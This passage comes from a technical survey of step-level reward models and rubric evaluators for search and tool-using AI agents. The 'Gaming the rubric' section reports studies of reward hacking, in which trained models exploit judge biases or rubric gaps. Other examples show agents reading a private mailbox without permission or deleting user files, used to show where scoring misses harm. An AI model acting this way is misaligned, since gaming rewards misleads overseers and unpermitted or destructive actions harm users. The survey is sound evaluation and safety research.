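| Acquire | Any search | The query keeps details that could change the answer, such as the patient being a child. |
| Appraise | After a search has returned passages | The agent's claims match the passages it cites. |
| Apply | After a search has returned passages | The agent checks that the evidence fits this patient. |
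| Assess | Final answer | The agent admits where the evidence is weak. |

Zhang and colleagues drafted 26 criteria with clinicians and tried them on 300 trajectories. They merged criteria whose results were strongly correlated, removed those that nearly all trajectories met or nearly all failed, and rewrote those that rarely applied. After three rounds and a final edit by a medical expert, 15 criteria remained, three for each dimension.

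The scoring works like this:

1. A rule selects the dimensions. A first search is judged on Ask and Acquire, which is six criteria. A later search is judged on Acquire, Appraise and Apply, which is nine.
2. A language model reads the step and the latest search results, then marks each criterion as met (1) or unmet (0).
3. The training program compares each mark with the average for similar steps, meaning steps from other attempts at the same question that followed similar search results. If six of eight such steps state the question clearly, doing so earns 0.25 and failing to do so costs 0.75.
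4. It combines these values into one number and rescales it within the group.
5. It multiplies that number by 0.05 and adds it to GRPO's signal for the final answer.

Because of the third step, the agent gains no advantage from criteria so easy that every attempt meets them.

Across seven medical benchmarks, the average accuracy was:

| Reward | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
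| Final answer only | 41.0% | 56.5% |
| Final answer and one process score for the whole trajectory | 41.5% | 56.8% |
| Final answer and a process score for each step | 47.8% | 61.2% |

Almost all of the gain therefore came from scoring each step. With one score for the whole trajectory, an early search gets credit or blame for things it didn't control, such as how well the final answer expresses uncertainty. When the models were first trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 trajectories, the gain over rewarding only the final answer was much smaller, at 1.1 and 2.1 points.

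Zhang and colleagues also removed the dimensions from the small model's reward one at a time. Removing Acquire, Appraise, Apply or Assess lowered the model's score on the removed dimension by eight to nine points. Removing Ask lowered the Ask score by only 3.2 points but lowered the Assess score by 4.8, so the dimensions aren't independent.

Some of the criteria reward a way of writing as much as good judgment. One requires the agent to name a tempting but wrong hypothesis and then reject it. An agent that saw the right answer immediately would fail this criterion, while one that invented a wrong hypothesis for show could pass.

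### Criteria written for each step

Fixed criteria can also become outdated during training. Once an agent has learned to search, for instance, asking whether it searched no longer separates good attempts from bad ones. In Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ARCO*, the evaluator therefore writes new criteria for every step and continues to learn alongside the agent. The procedure is:

1. The agent chooses an action, either a search or a final answer.
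2. The evaluator reads the question, the history and the action, and writes three short criteria. For a second search, one might be whether the query targets the fact that is still missing.
3. It reads all of this again together with the criteria and gives three scores between −1 and 1.
4. The average of the three is the step's score.
5. After the attempt, training adjusts the evaluator so that its step scores add up to the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training also adjusts the agent, favouring actions that led to higher scores from that point on than is usual for steps in the same position.

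The evaluator first learns from criteria and scores written by GPT-5.4. During later training, a penalty keeps its wording close to those examples. Without this penalty, the criteria could turn into meaningless text that happened to produce convenient scores.

Tian and colleagues trained two small agents on each of three question-answering collections. Their method had the highest accuracy in all six cases, by 0.8 to 2.8 points, or 4 to 14 questions out of 500. Like *FaithMed*, they found little benefit in judging whole trajectories against a rubric. On HotpotQA with Qwen3-4B, three methods that did this reached 32.2% to 38.0%, while two that rewarded only the final answer reached 39.4% and 41.0%.

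The ablations on HotpotQA suggest that tailoring the criteria to the step matters:

| Evaluator | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 42.8% | 36.4% |
| Criteria written without seeing the history | 41.6% | 35.4% |
| No written criteria | 39.8% | 35.2% |
| The same three criteria for every step | 38.0% | 35.0% |

Fixed criteria did slightly worse here than no criteria, although with Qwen3-4B on 2WikiMultiHopQA they did better, at 63.8% against 62.4%.

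The scores distinguish successful attempts from failed ones much less reliably for searches than for final answers. A search from a successful attempt scores higher than one from a failed attempt only 58% to 65% of the time, compared with 82% to 87% for final answers. The low figure for searches is partly expected, because failed attempts also contain good searches. But Tian and colleagues also blame their training rule, which constrains only the sum of the step scores, as in *HISR*.

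### Several judgments, one number

All four of these evaluators consider several things about a step, but they differ in what they return:

| | What the evaluator returns | What the agent's training or selection uses |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | A written analysis and one total | The total |
| Kim and colleagues | A verdict on each checklist item | The average |
| Zhang and colleagues | A mark for each criterion that applies | One combined number |
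| Tian and colleagues | Three scores | The average |

PPR's evaluator assesses several qualities but outputs one number. Its analysis may mention a bad query, but a program can't easily act on that. The other three return separate judgments, which the system then merges.

A single number is enough to rank candidates if the merging rule is right, but it doesn't show why a step scored badly. A useful search that the agent had no permission to run and a useless search that it was allowed to run could both score 0.5. The system should block the first and improve the query for the second. The program that monitors coding agents keeps this information because its message to the agent depends on the problem it found.

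Separate scores are only useful if each is accurate. *RubricRAG* (2026) cites several studies in which judging criteria separately gave better results than giving a single overall score, though these studies assessed written text rather than agents' actions. In ToolComp, however, labels on the parts of a step led to worse results than labels on whole steps. In *ARCO*, individual scores may drift away from their criteria because, after the initial training, only the average of the three scores has to fit the outcome.

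### Weighted sums and vetoes

The usual way to combine separate scores is a weighted average. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives the standard formula:

(w₁s₁ + … + wₖsₖ) ÷ (w₁ + … + wₖ)

Here s is 1 if the step meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the criterion's weight.

Suppose an agent needs a customer's address. It could read a colleague's private mailbox, which contains the address, or look in the order database, which gives only the city:

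| Criterion | Weight | Private mailbox | Order database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sought | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Permissions | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Arguments | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Cost | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted average | | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| With a veto on permissions | | 0 | 0.60 |

The forbidden step gets the higher weighted average because its useful information makes up for the missing permission. A veto sets the score to 0 whenever the agent lacks permission.

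A larger weight on permissions could also rank every permitted step above every forbidden one, but it would have to exceed the other weights combined, which total 7 here. With a weight of 8, every permitted step would score at least 0.53, and all the differences in usefulness among them would have to fit between 0.53 and 1.

A veto on one step can still be outweighed by the other steps when the system averages scores over the trajectory. If nine steps score 0.9 and a forbidden one scores 0, the average is 0.81, which is higher than the average for ten permitted steps that score 0.8 each. The veto therefore has to stop the action before it runs or apply to the whole trajectory.

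Vetoes also make false alarms more harmful. If an evaluator wrongly vetoes 2% of acceptable steps and these errors are independent, about a third of 20-step trajectories (1 − 0.98²⁰) will contain at least one wrong veto. So a veto works best for rules that a program can check exactly, such as which folders the agent may change. A weighted score is safer for qualities that require judgment, such as how good a plan is.

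PPR already has a veto for formatting: its evaluator is instructed to score a step 0 if any part lacks the required tags. None of the four methods includes permissions in its criteria. In three of them, the agent can only search and answer, so few actions would need to be forbidden. Web agents can do more damage, such as making a purchase the user didn't want. None of these studies compared a veto with a weighted sum on the same steps, so the argument for vetoes is based on arithmetic rather than a direct test.

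Some criteria also depend on others. *GEAR* (2026) found that weighted sums can give credit for a criterion whose prerequisite has failed, according to the rubric survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026). For example, the repeated death-rate search gets a point for a clear query even though the search was unnecessary. Ma and colleagues' combined label avoids this by giving every unnecessary call a 0.

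### Do the criteria measure different things?

Criteria often overlap, which gives some faults unintended extra weight. The Japan agent lost five of nine points for overlooking the death rate. A step that deletes the wrong draft might fail only on arguments and side effects and pass on the other six qualities that apply. Its average would be 0.75, higher than that of a wasted search, even though it destroyed the user's work.

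Adding criteria can make this worse. Tian and colleagues had their evaluator write one, three, five, seven or nine criteria per step. Accuracy on HotpotQA was 41.0%, 42.8%, 41.4%, 40.6% and 42.4%, respectively, so using more than three had no clear benefit. Even the sets of nine covered only about three distinct themes, mostly repeated in different words.

Merging correlated criteria, as Zhang and colleagues did, reduces the double counting. But two criteria can agree on nearly every step and still differ in a rare case that matters. For example, an agent that chooses the right tool almost always has permission to use it, but merging those two criteria would hide the steps where it doesn't.

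Scores can also suffer from the halo effect, where a judge's overall impression influences every score. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured this in 12 language models that graded essays on several traits, by calculating how strongly each model's scores on different traits were still correlated after accounting for the essay's overall level. The correlation averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across models. It is hard to tell whether the effect is weaker or stronger in people, because the figures for the same human graders ranged from 0 to 0.26 under one calibration and from 0.36 to 0.59 under another.

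Judging each criterion in a separate call should help prevent a halo effect, which is why *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses this as its main method. Separate calls are slower, so Zhang and colleagues put all the criteria for a step into one call. *ARCO* derives all three scores from the same internal summary of the step, so it offers little protection against a halo effect.

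### Gaming the rubric

An agent trained on a rubric may learn to satisfy the criteria without doing better work, for example by exploiting the judge's mistakes. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built a test environment in which they give the judge a known bias and watch for when the model starts to exploit it.

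Better judges don't solve the whole problem, because the rubric may leave something out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used three leading models to compare a model before and after training with a strong judge and a rubric for medical answers. The three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. The judgments made without a rubric could be wrong too, but a reversal that large suggests that training improved what the rubric measured at the expense of other qualities.

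These experiments tested written answers, and agent steps may be harder or easier to game. The results in *FaithMed* are somewhat reassuring because the agents also answered more questions correctly, which they couldn't have done just by writing phrases that the judge scored highly.

Researchers have recently proposed two ways to reduce the problem. *Rubric Dropout* hides a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the model never optimises for exactly the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in the rubric and repairs them before training starts. Dropout makes existing criteria harder to exploit, but it can't supply a missing one. If a rubric for agents doesn't cover permissions, somebody has to add that criterion.

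## Scoring a step by how much it raises the chance of success

A rubric covers only the qualities its author thought of. Another way to score a step is to measure whether it makes a right answer more likely, regardless of how the step looks.

The measurement starts from the success rate after a step, which is also *Math-Shepherd*'s soft label. For step t it is

qₜ = rollouts that end in the right answer ÷ all rollouts from that point

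and the step's progress is the change in that rate:

progressₜ = qₜ − qₜ₋₁

Here q₀ is the success rate before the first step. In reinforcement learning, the success rate is usually called a Q-value, and progress is called an advantage. *PRInTS* uses a scaled version of progress called information gain.

Suppose an agent has to find the year of birth of the architect who designed a museum. Eight rollouts from each point give these results:

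| Step | Right answers out of 8 | Hard label | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | | |
| 1. Searches for the museum and gets its opening hours | 2 | good | 0 |
| 2. Opens the museum's history page, which names the architect | 6 | good | +4/8 |
| 3. Searches for the name and opens a page about a namesake | 5 | good | −1/8 |
| 4. Adds "architect" to the query and finds a biography | 7 | good | +2/8 |

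*Math-Shepherd*'s hard rule labels all four steps good because at least one rollout succeeds after each. *GenPRM*'s rule does too, because the drop from 6 successful rollouts to 5 stays above its threshold of 0.8 times 6. The soft label separates the steps, but it scores the namesake page (5/8) above the opening hours (2/8), even though the namesake page set the agent back slightly and the opening hours did no harm. Only progress shows that step 2 mattered most.

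The four changes add up to 5/8, the difference between the last success rate and the first. An agent therefore can't raise its total by adding detours, because coming back only recovers what it lost by leaving. If each step were scored by the success rate itself instead of the change, every extra step taken from a promising position would add to the total.

Eight rollouts give only a rough estimate, and progress is noisier than the success rate because it combines the chance errors of two points. For step 3, the standard error (the typical size of a chance error) is about 0.23, nearly twice the measured change, so the namesake page may have done no harm. Reducing the error to 0.05 would take roughly 170 rollouts from each point.

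### The case for rewarding the change

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argued for this measure in mathematics. They held that step scores are there to help a model reach right answers, so they don't have to measure whether each step is correct. A model may need trivial, repetitive or even wrong steps to reach a solution.

Setlur and colleagues illustrate the difference with beam search, which keeps a fixed number of partial solutions, tries several next steps for each and keeps the best results. In their example, one step lowers the success rate by 0.05 from a promising position, and another raises it by 0.20 from a weaker one. A search that ranks steps by success rate drops the partial solution that was improving and keeps the one that was getting worse. They therefore score a step by its success rate plus its progress, with a weight that sets how much progress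 counts.

A step's progress is the success rate after it minus the success rate before it. Ranking steps by progress and ranking them by the success rate afterward can give different orders only when the steps start from different positions. If an agent is choosing among five possible next calls, all five start from the same success rate, so subtracting that rate doesn't change their order. Progress matters more for comparing partial trajectories and for giving credit to the steps of a finished one.

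Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that progress can serve as an optimal step reward whichever model finishes the rollouts, while rewarding success rates can lead to worse behaviour. They also prove that learning from outcomes alone is not much harder statistically than learning from step rewards, if the training data covers enough of the relevant situations. If that is right, any advantage of step rewards probably comes from the limits of current training algorithms.

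### Who should finish the task

The theorem allows any model to finish the rollouts, but in practice the choice matters a great deal. Setlur and colleagues call this model the prover and explain why three obvious choices fail:

- **The model in training.** Its own progress adds nothing to reinforcement learning, because the standard algorithm already works out how much better each step did than expected. The resulting update is the same as with final answers alone.
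- **A very strong model.** It can solve the problem from almost any point, so nearly every step shows zero progress.
- **A very weak model.** It fails from almost any point, with the same result.

A strong prover harms training more when the reward is its success rate after a step than when the reward is how much the step raises that rate. When Setlur and colleagues trained models on a strong prover's success rate, the models learned only to rephrase the question. The prover is still nearly certain to succeed after each rephrasing, so each one earns close to the maximum reward.

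A useful prover has to distinguish between the steps that the model actually takes, without ranking them very differently from the model itself. One way to get such a prover is to give the model K attempts and count a success if any of them is right. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. Suppose a step raises p from 5% to 20%:

| Attempts (K) | Success rate before | Success rate after | Progress |
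|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| 32 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.19 |

The step's effect is easier to see with four attempts, but begins to be hidden with 32. Setlur and colleagues also found that four attempts worked better than two or 32 in beam search with a 2-billion-parameter model. The best prover can be weaker than the model it helps. A 9-billion-parameter model was a better prover for a 27-billion-parameter model than the larger model itself.

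In tests on MATH problems with Google's Gemma 2 models, beam search guided by progress was over 8% more accurate than using an ORM to choose among complete solutions, and 1.5 to 5 times more compute-efficient. Using progress as an extra reward in training also beat training on outcomes alone by more than 7%.

### Two frameworks called AgentPRM

Two separate projects applied these measures to agents under the same name. The first, *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, February 2025), avoids restarting the agent from every step. Choudhury ran the agent several times on each task, grouped the runs that had taken the same action after the same history, and averaged their outcomes to estimate the success rate after that action. An estimate uses more than one run only when runs share the same history and action, and Choudhury notes that few positions came up more than once. Such overlap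 is probably even rarer on the open web than in ALFWorld, the household simulation used in the paper.

After three rounds of training the evaluator and then the agent, a 3-billion-parameter agent's success rate in ALFWorld rose from 64.9% to 88.1%. It reached 91.0% when the evaluator also chose among 16 candidate actions at every turn. But training for too long against one evaluator lowered the success rate, which in one run fell from 82% to 70% while the evaluator's scores kept rising.

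Choudhury also trained the evaluator to compare actions from the same position instead of predicting each one's success rate, and found little difference. One explanation he gives is that the comparisons left less data to train on. Another may be that he used the scores only to rank actions from the same position, where success rate and progress give the same ranking.

The second *AgentPRM*, by Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), uses both measures. They argue that an agent's actions aren't clearly right or wrong, since an agent that clicks the wrong button can often go back. They call the success rate after a step its promise. Promise alone can undervalue a necessary detour, such as leaving a page to log in before posting a comment there.

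Their evaluator outputs one number per step, the promise, and its training minimizes the sum of two errors:

- the difference between the predicted promise and its target value;
- the difference between the predicted change in promise since the last step and the target change.

The second error teaches the evaluator about progress. When it chooses among attempts or actions, though, the score it uses is still the promise.

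The target values come from whole trajectories, without extra rollouts from each step. Xi and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each task. The target for a trajectory's last step is the outcome. The target for each earlier step is a weighted average of the outcome and the evaluator's current predictions for that step and the ones after it. This technique, called temporal-difference learning, uses the evaluator's later predictions to correct its earlier ones. With their setting of 0.95 and no other discounting, the outcome makes up 0.95⁵, or about 77%, of the target for a step five steps before the end. The labels therefore still largely copy the outcome, and the evaluator has to learn from many trajectories which steps tend to precede success.

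Xi and colleagues tested the evaluator on WebShop, the shopping simulation; BabyAI, where an agent moves objects around a grid; and TextCraft, where it makes Minecraft items from ingredients. The agent had 3 billion parameters, and the beam search kept eight partial trajectories and tried eight actions from each:

| | WebShop | BabyAI | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 46.0 | 67.4 | 29.8 |
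| Search with an ORM | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
| Search with promise only | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| Search with AgentPRM | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

The figures are percentage success rates, except for BabyAI, where they are average rewards. Removing the progress term from AgentPRM's training lowered the results. On GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics problems, the same search scored 73.4% with AgentPRM and 72.9% with an ORM. The method therefore helped much more on two of the three agent tasks than in mathematics.

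Xi and colleagues also compared their targets with labels from 16 rollouts per step. The rollouts used 1.9 times as many tokens on WebShop and produced a worse evaluator, at 70.5% against 76.0%. But those labels followed the hard rule, which discards most of the information from the 16 rollouts, so the comparison doesn't show how well the actual success rates would have worked as targets.

A later test by Oh and colleagues was less favourable. They reproduced AgentPRM for a 7-billion-parameter agent and used it to choose among eight WebShop attempts. Its choices succeeded on 33% of 100 tasks, compared with 31% for an average attempt and 45% for always picking a successful attempt when there was one. The test didn't use beam search, which may partly explain the weaker result.

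### Getting scores from a model that is already trained

Oh and colleagues' own method, Progress Advantage, from June 2026, needs no rollouts and no special training. It uses two versions of a language model, one from after reinforcement learning and an earlier one, called the reference. Reinforcement learning usually limits how far a model may drift from its reference. It therefore makes an action much more likely only if the extra reward is worth the drift. The increase in probability is then a measure of the action's value:

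progress advantage = β × log(probability under the trained model ÷ probability under the reference)

Here β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model. If the trained model gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference gives it 0.2, the logarithm is about 1.1. If the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.4, the logarithm is about −1.4. Another rule combines the token scores into a score for each step or trajectory.

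Oh and colleagues prove that, if training has found the best possible model, this quantity equals how much better an action is than the model's average action in the same position. The proof holds even when tools return unpredictable outputs. The method doesn't require rerunning anything, so it also works for agents that send emails or delete files.

They tested it by choosing among eight attempts at each task. The table shows how often the choice succeeded with Qwen3.5-9B, in per cent:

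| | BFCL | WebShop | AgentDojo | τ²-Bench, airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempt | 38.5 | 26.4 | 89.0 | 64.8 |
| Single attempt without random sampling | 42.5 | 21.0 | 94.8 | 60.0 |
| Choice by a 14-billion-parameter mathematical PRM | 40.0 | 33.0 | 88.7 | 58.0 |
| Choice by Progress Advantage | 42.5 | 42.0 | 91.8 | 72.0 |
| Perfect choice | 48.0 | 49.0 | 94.8 | 78.0 |

Progress Advantage beat the mathematical PRM on all four benchmarks, but on BFCL and AgentDojo, a set of office, banking and travel tasks, it did no better than a single attempt without random sampling. The results are also optimistic because Oh and colleagues picked the best of 25 ways to combine the token scores for each benchmark and model. When they used the same way for all of them, Progress Advantage's average rank among the methods worsened from 1.5 to 2.4 but was still the best.

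The method also needs the right reference model, which developers rarely publish. Oh and colleagues tested this by training their own small model on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, so they knew the true reference. With it, they picked a successful attempt out of 128 for all 64 starting positions. When they used the public base model instead, their picks were only 4.1 points better than random. On FrozenLake, a game in which the intended move works only 80% of the time, picks made with the true reference still fell well short of perfect.

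### Comparing calls before making one

*Choosing Before Acting* (Li, Zhang et al., October 2026) proposes estimating the success rate of several possible tool calls before running any of them. Early measurements in the paper suggest why this could help. At 49% of the decision points examined, the tool the model preferred had a lower success rate than an alternative. Mistakes were also hard to undo, with 95% of failed trajectories still unrecoverable after the agent went back one step and 76% after four steps.

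A record of past work shows only what happened after the call that the agent made, not after the ones it rejected. Li and colleagues therefore built pairs of alternative calls from three sources:

1. **Past trajectories.** They group similar situations in which agents chose different tools and compare how often each choice led to success.
2. **A simulator.** It represents tools as points in a network, with links between tools that agents have used in sequence. Each tool gets a random probability of success and each link a random reliability, both based on past use. The value of a path is the product of these numbers, so two tools at 0.9 and 0.8 joined by a link at 0.95 give 0.68.
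3. **A language model.** It imagines several steps after each of the two calls and judges whether the task would succeed. The share of positive judgments over repeated attempts is the call's value.

The evaluator learns from these pairs to predict the value of each call and the difference in value between them. It also learns to output a confidence score. The agent proposes several calls, and the system runs the one with the highest value multiplied by confidence. The evaluator's scores also serve as a reward in the agent's training.

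The table shows the share of tasks completed with a 7-billion-parameter agent, in per cent. Toolathlon tasks take about 13.5 calls on average, TOUCAN tasks 3.2 and TRAJECT-Bench tasks 6.4:

| | Toolathlon | TOUCAN | TRAJECT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues' AgentPRM | 24.7 | 28.3 | 27.8 |
| Best earlier method on each benchmark | 32.7 | 32.7 | 43.2 |
| Li and colleagues' method | 47.8 | 54.2 | 48.3 |

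Removing the training on gaps lowered the average over all benchmarks and two agents from 49.7% to 41.9%, which supports the emphasis on comparison. Removing the simulator instead lowered it more, to 38.6%. This is surprising because the simulator has no information about the task. Its formula gives every frequently used tool about the same average probability of success, so it largely provides information about which tools usually follow which. Part of the method's strength may therefore come from learning the usual order of calls rather than from estimating what a call will do for a particular task.

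### What a better estimate could fix

Extra rollouts reduce chance errors but take a lot of compute. Setlur and colleagues found that when compute is limited, it is better to cover more solutions with few rollouts per step, and when more is available, to run more rollouts per step. *SCAN* (2025) addresses both the compute demand and the noise by adapting the training to unreliable labels.

Noise doesn't explain every weakness of rollout labels. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* compared three sources of labels on ProcessBench. Human labels gave the best results despite the smallest dataset, a language model's judgments came second, and rollouts came last despite the largest dataset. Even exact success rates might be a poor way to find a solution's first wrong step, because a model can recover from that step and still succeed.

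Luck in the environment is easier to deal with. If a sensible search times out, the success rate may fall even though the agent chose well. Averaging over the results the search could have returned would separate the quality of the choice from luck, but this requires running the search several times or predicting what it would return.

Progress also depends on which agent finishes the task. Suppose an agent finds the figure it needs in a Japanese document. The chance of success might rise from 1/8 to 7/8 for an agent that reads Japanese but stay at 1/8 for one that doesn't. More rollouts with the wrong agent would make the estimate more precise without correcting it. Developers therefore have to estimate progress using an agent whose abilities resemble those of the one that will continue the work, and repeat the estimate if those abilities change. Small mismatches may be tolerable, because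 Setlur and colleagues kept the same prover throughout training and it still helped after the model had surpassed it.

A lucky guess can get too much credit partly because its progress is estimated from that one guess. Suppose an agent with a success rate of 2/8 guesses the answer correctly. Every rollout from there repeats the guess, so the success rate rises to 8/8 and the guess earns progress of +6/8. But if such guesses are right only one time in ten, averaging over many guesses from the same point would give a success rate of 0.10 and progress of −0.15. A trained evaluator does some of this averaging because it doesn't have the answer key and instead learns how often similar guesses succeed.

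### What needs a separate criterion

Averaging doesn't help if the agent guesses right every time, as a model might with Japan's future population. The unsupported answer gets full credit even when the estimated chance of success is accurate, so the evaluator has to check separately whether the answer is supported.

Success rates also require some way to recognize success. If a user asks whether their town should build a tram line, a thousand rollouts produce a thousand reports and no answer key to check them against. The methods above offer three substitutes, each of which changes what the score means:

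- Li and colleagues had GPT-4o read each test trajectory and decide whether it had completed the task. Success then means GPT-4o's approval.
- Choudhury trained another evaluator, InversePRM, to tell an expert's steps from the agent's own. With 10,000 expert demonstrations and no outcome rewards, the agent reached 86.6% in ALFWorld, close to the expert's 91.0%. Its scores measure resemblance to the expert.
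- Progress Advantage needs no answer to the task at hand, but its scores reflect whatever the developers rewarded when they trained the model.

The most serious gap in this score is that it misses harm that doesn't affect the answer. Suppose the agent looking for the architect deletes one of the user's files. It can still find the year of birth, so the success rate is 6/8 before and after, and the deletion gets a progress of 0, the same as the harmless search that returned opening hours. If the deletion freed disk space that a later program needed, its progress would be positive. More rollouts would make these scores more precise, but the scores would still miss the harm.

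One remedy is to change what counts as success. AgentDojo, for example, requires the correct final state as well as a properly completed task. If the check covered the user's files, every rollout after the deletion would fail, and the deletion's progress would be −6/8. But such a check catches only the damage its author anticipated, and some violations do no damage. Reading a colleague's private mailbox, for example, may leave the state unchanged, so only a rule about permissions would catch it.

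## PRInTS, an evaluator built for steps that search and use tools

Lee and colleagues built PRInTS to replace the evaluators they criticise. It writes an analysis of a proposed agent step, as a rubric-based evaluator does, but it learns its scores from rollouts, so a high score should mean that the step makes a right answer more likely. It also keeps a running summary of the agent's work and reads that instead of the full history. Lee and colleagues tested it on agents that answer factual questions by searching the web, browsing pages and running code, and presented it at ACL, a leading conference on language processing, in July 2026.

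### From eight rollouts to a score

To label a step, Lee and colleagues have Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, finish the task eight times from that point. The step's information gain is its progress (the change in success rate) multiplied by four:

information gainₜ = (qₜ − qₜ₋₁) × 4

The factor is half the number of rollouts. Scores therefore run from −4 to +4, and each additional successful rollout is worth 0.5.

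One training question asks in which city the director of a certain 2020 documentary took part in an event in July 1965. The agent has worked out that the film is *Zappa* and its director is Alex Winter, and half of the rollouts from this point succeed. Two possible next steps are:

| Next step | Success rate before | Success rate after | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for Winter's date of birth | 0.50 | 0.875 | +1.5 |
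| Assume that the question contains a mistake, and search for where the 1963 film *Run Home Slow* premiered | 0.50 | 0 | −2 |

Winter was born in July 1965, so the event is presumably his own birth. Neither step has the date right. In the first, the agent puts his birth in 1961 and then concludes that he wasn't alive in 1965, which contradicts that date. An evaluator that checked only the logic would mark this step wrong. But the agent also looks the date up instead of relying on its memory, and that matters more for the answer than the faulty reasoning.

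"Information gain" usually means a reduction in uncertainty, whether or not the resulting belief is true. By that definition, an agent that becomes certain of a wrong answer has gained information, but PRInTS would give it a negative score. Other work on search agents uses the term for a rise in the model's confidence in the right answer. *Information Gain-Based Policy Optimization* (Wang et al.) calculates this rise from the model's own probabilities, which avoids the computation that rollouts require. *IG-Search* (2026) compares the model's confidence after reading the documents it found with its confidence after reading uninformative ones, and notes that this isn't information gain in the strict sense either.

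PRInTS has to predict a step's value from the history alone, but its training scores come from rollouts, so they also reflect what tended to happen after the step. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) measured how much this kind of hindsight changes a judge's ranking of the actions in a trajectory. The judge ranked them by how much they contributed, first from the history up to each action and then from the full trajectory, and actions moved by 3.30 places on average.

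### Building pairs of steps

Lee and colleagues collect their training data in pairs of alternative steps from the same position:

1. The eight rollouts from the current point begin with eight different next steps. One step comes from a rollout that reached the right answer, and another comes at random from the rest.
2. Eight new rollouts from each of the two steps give their information gains.
3. The step with the higher score becomes the winner, even if it was the one picked at random.
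4. The next pair starts from the winner. The process ends when the success rate reaches 100% or 0%, because there is then nothing left to measure.

This produced 2,294 pairs from 4,344 questions. A weaker model produces fewer pairs because it reaches 0% sooner. On a sample of 400 questions, Qwen3-32B produced 240 pairs and Qwen3-14B produced 169, although their average scores were similar.

Lee and colleagues also measured the noise on 400 questions, treating the success rate over 32 rollouts per step as the true rate. With eight rollouts, the variance of the success rate was 0.011, or a typical error of about 0.10. Information gain depends on two such rates, so its typical error is about 0.6, slightly more than the 0.5 that one rollout contributes.

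The order within a pair is much more reliable. With four rollouts, it differed from the order under 32 rollouts in 3.6% of cases, and with sixteen, in 1.8%. The order rarely changes because the scores in most pairs are far apart, with winners averaging +1.87 and losers −1.21. A small bias probably remains, because the higher of two noisy estimates tends to be too high. The winner's success rate is the starting point for the next pair, so the next scores will tend to be too low.

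### Two rewards and a weight

PRInTS starts from Qwen3-4B and learns to score steps through GRPO. For each step in a pair, it writes four analyses that each end in a score. Two rewards apply to every score:

- The score reward is 1 − |information gain − predicted score| ÷ 8. It is highest when the prediction is exact.
- The comparison reward checks the score against the four scores for the other step in the pair. Each comparison that puts the two steps in the right order counts +1 and each that doesn't counts −1, and the reward is the average.

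The total reward is the score reward plus the weighted comparison reward. The weight is the difference between the two information gains, divided by 8, so pairs whose order could be due to chance have less influence.

For the two steps about Alex Winter, the weight is (1.5 + 2) ÷ 8, or 0.44. Suppose one analysis of the winning step gives a score of 1.0, and the four analyses of the losing step give −2, −1, 0.5 and 2. The score reward is 1 − 0.5 ÷ 8, or 0.94. Three of the four comparisons are right, so the comparison reward is 0.5, and the total is 0.94 + 0.44 × 0.5 = 1.16. If the two information gains were only 0.5 apart, the weight would be 0.06 and the comparisons would hardly affect the total.

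### A summary in place of the history

An agent's history grows with every search and page visit, and long histories can mislead an evaluator. In *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), a language model used a rubric to predict whether 500 unfinished coding attempts would succeed. Its average score rose from 0.431 at step 10 to 0.852 at step 100, although the attempts and their outcomes were the same. Its prediction error (cross-entropy) rose from 0.755 to 3.514, while always predicting 50% would have given 0.693.

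That drift is a problem when comparing steps at different points, but it matters less for PRInTS, which compares candidates that share a history. Lee and colleagues worry more that irrelevant text distracts the evaluator. They cite *LongRM* (2025), which tests how well reward models choose between answers to questions about long texts.

PRInTS therefore reads only four things: the question, a summary of the work so far, the latest tool output and the proposed step. Once the agent has taken a step, the same model updates the summary under six headings:

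- confirmed knowledge;
- uncertainty;
- previous hypotheses;
- previous actions;
- current hypothesis;
- current action.

In the Japan task, a good summary would list the death rate as confirmed knowledge, making it easy to see that the agent didn't need to search for it again. If the summary left it out, the evaluator might approve the repeated search. The agent still works from the full history, so it can have information that the evaluator no longer has.

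PRInTS learns to summarise by imitating summaries written by Qwen3-32B. Its training alternates between summarising and scoring, with four rounds of each, and takes 16 hours on eight GPUs.

### Choosing the next step

When PRInTS guides an agent, the agent proposes four candidates for its next step, PRInTS scores each one before its tool runs, and the agent takes the one with the highest score. This is best-of-n selection applied to single steps, with n = 4.

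One question in GAIA, the collection of research tasks, asks who composed a song that a rooster and a hamster perform in separate animated videos. One candidate step searched for the main details of the question. PRInTS scored it +2.0 because the agent stated that the song was unidentified and looked for it with a specific query. Another candidate step answered "Ben Schneider", based on a song the agent seemed to remember. PRInTS scored it −2.0 because the agent had no evidence that the song existed.

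PRInTS is prompted to choose criteria that suit the step. The suggested criteria are the logic of the reasoning, the choice of tool and arguments, consistency with earlier results, progress towards an answer, and how the agent expresses uncertainty. The prompt includes nothing about permissions or side effects, although the agents in these tests can run system commands. PRInTS also isn't given the number of steps the agent has left.

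Despite these criteria, PRInTS returns one number. The training rewards depend only on that number, so training does not penalize a wrong written analysis if the score is right. Lee and colleagues did not report an ablation that removes the written criteria, so it is unclear how much the criteria contribute.

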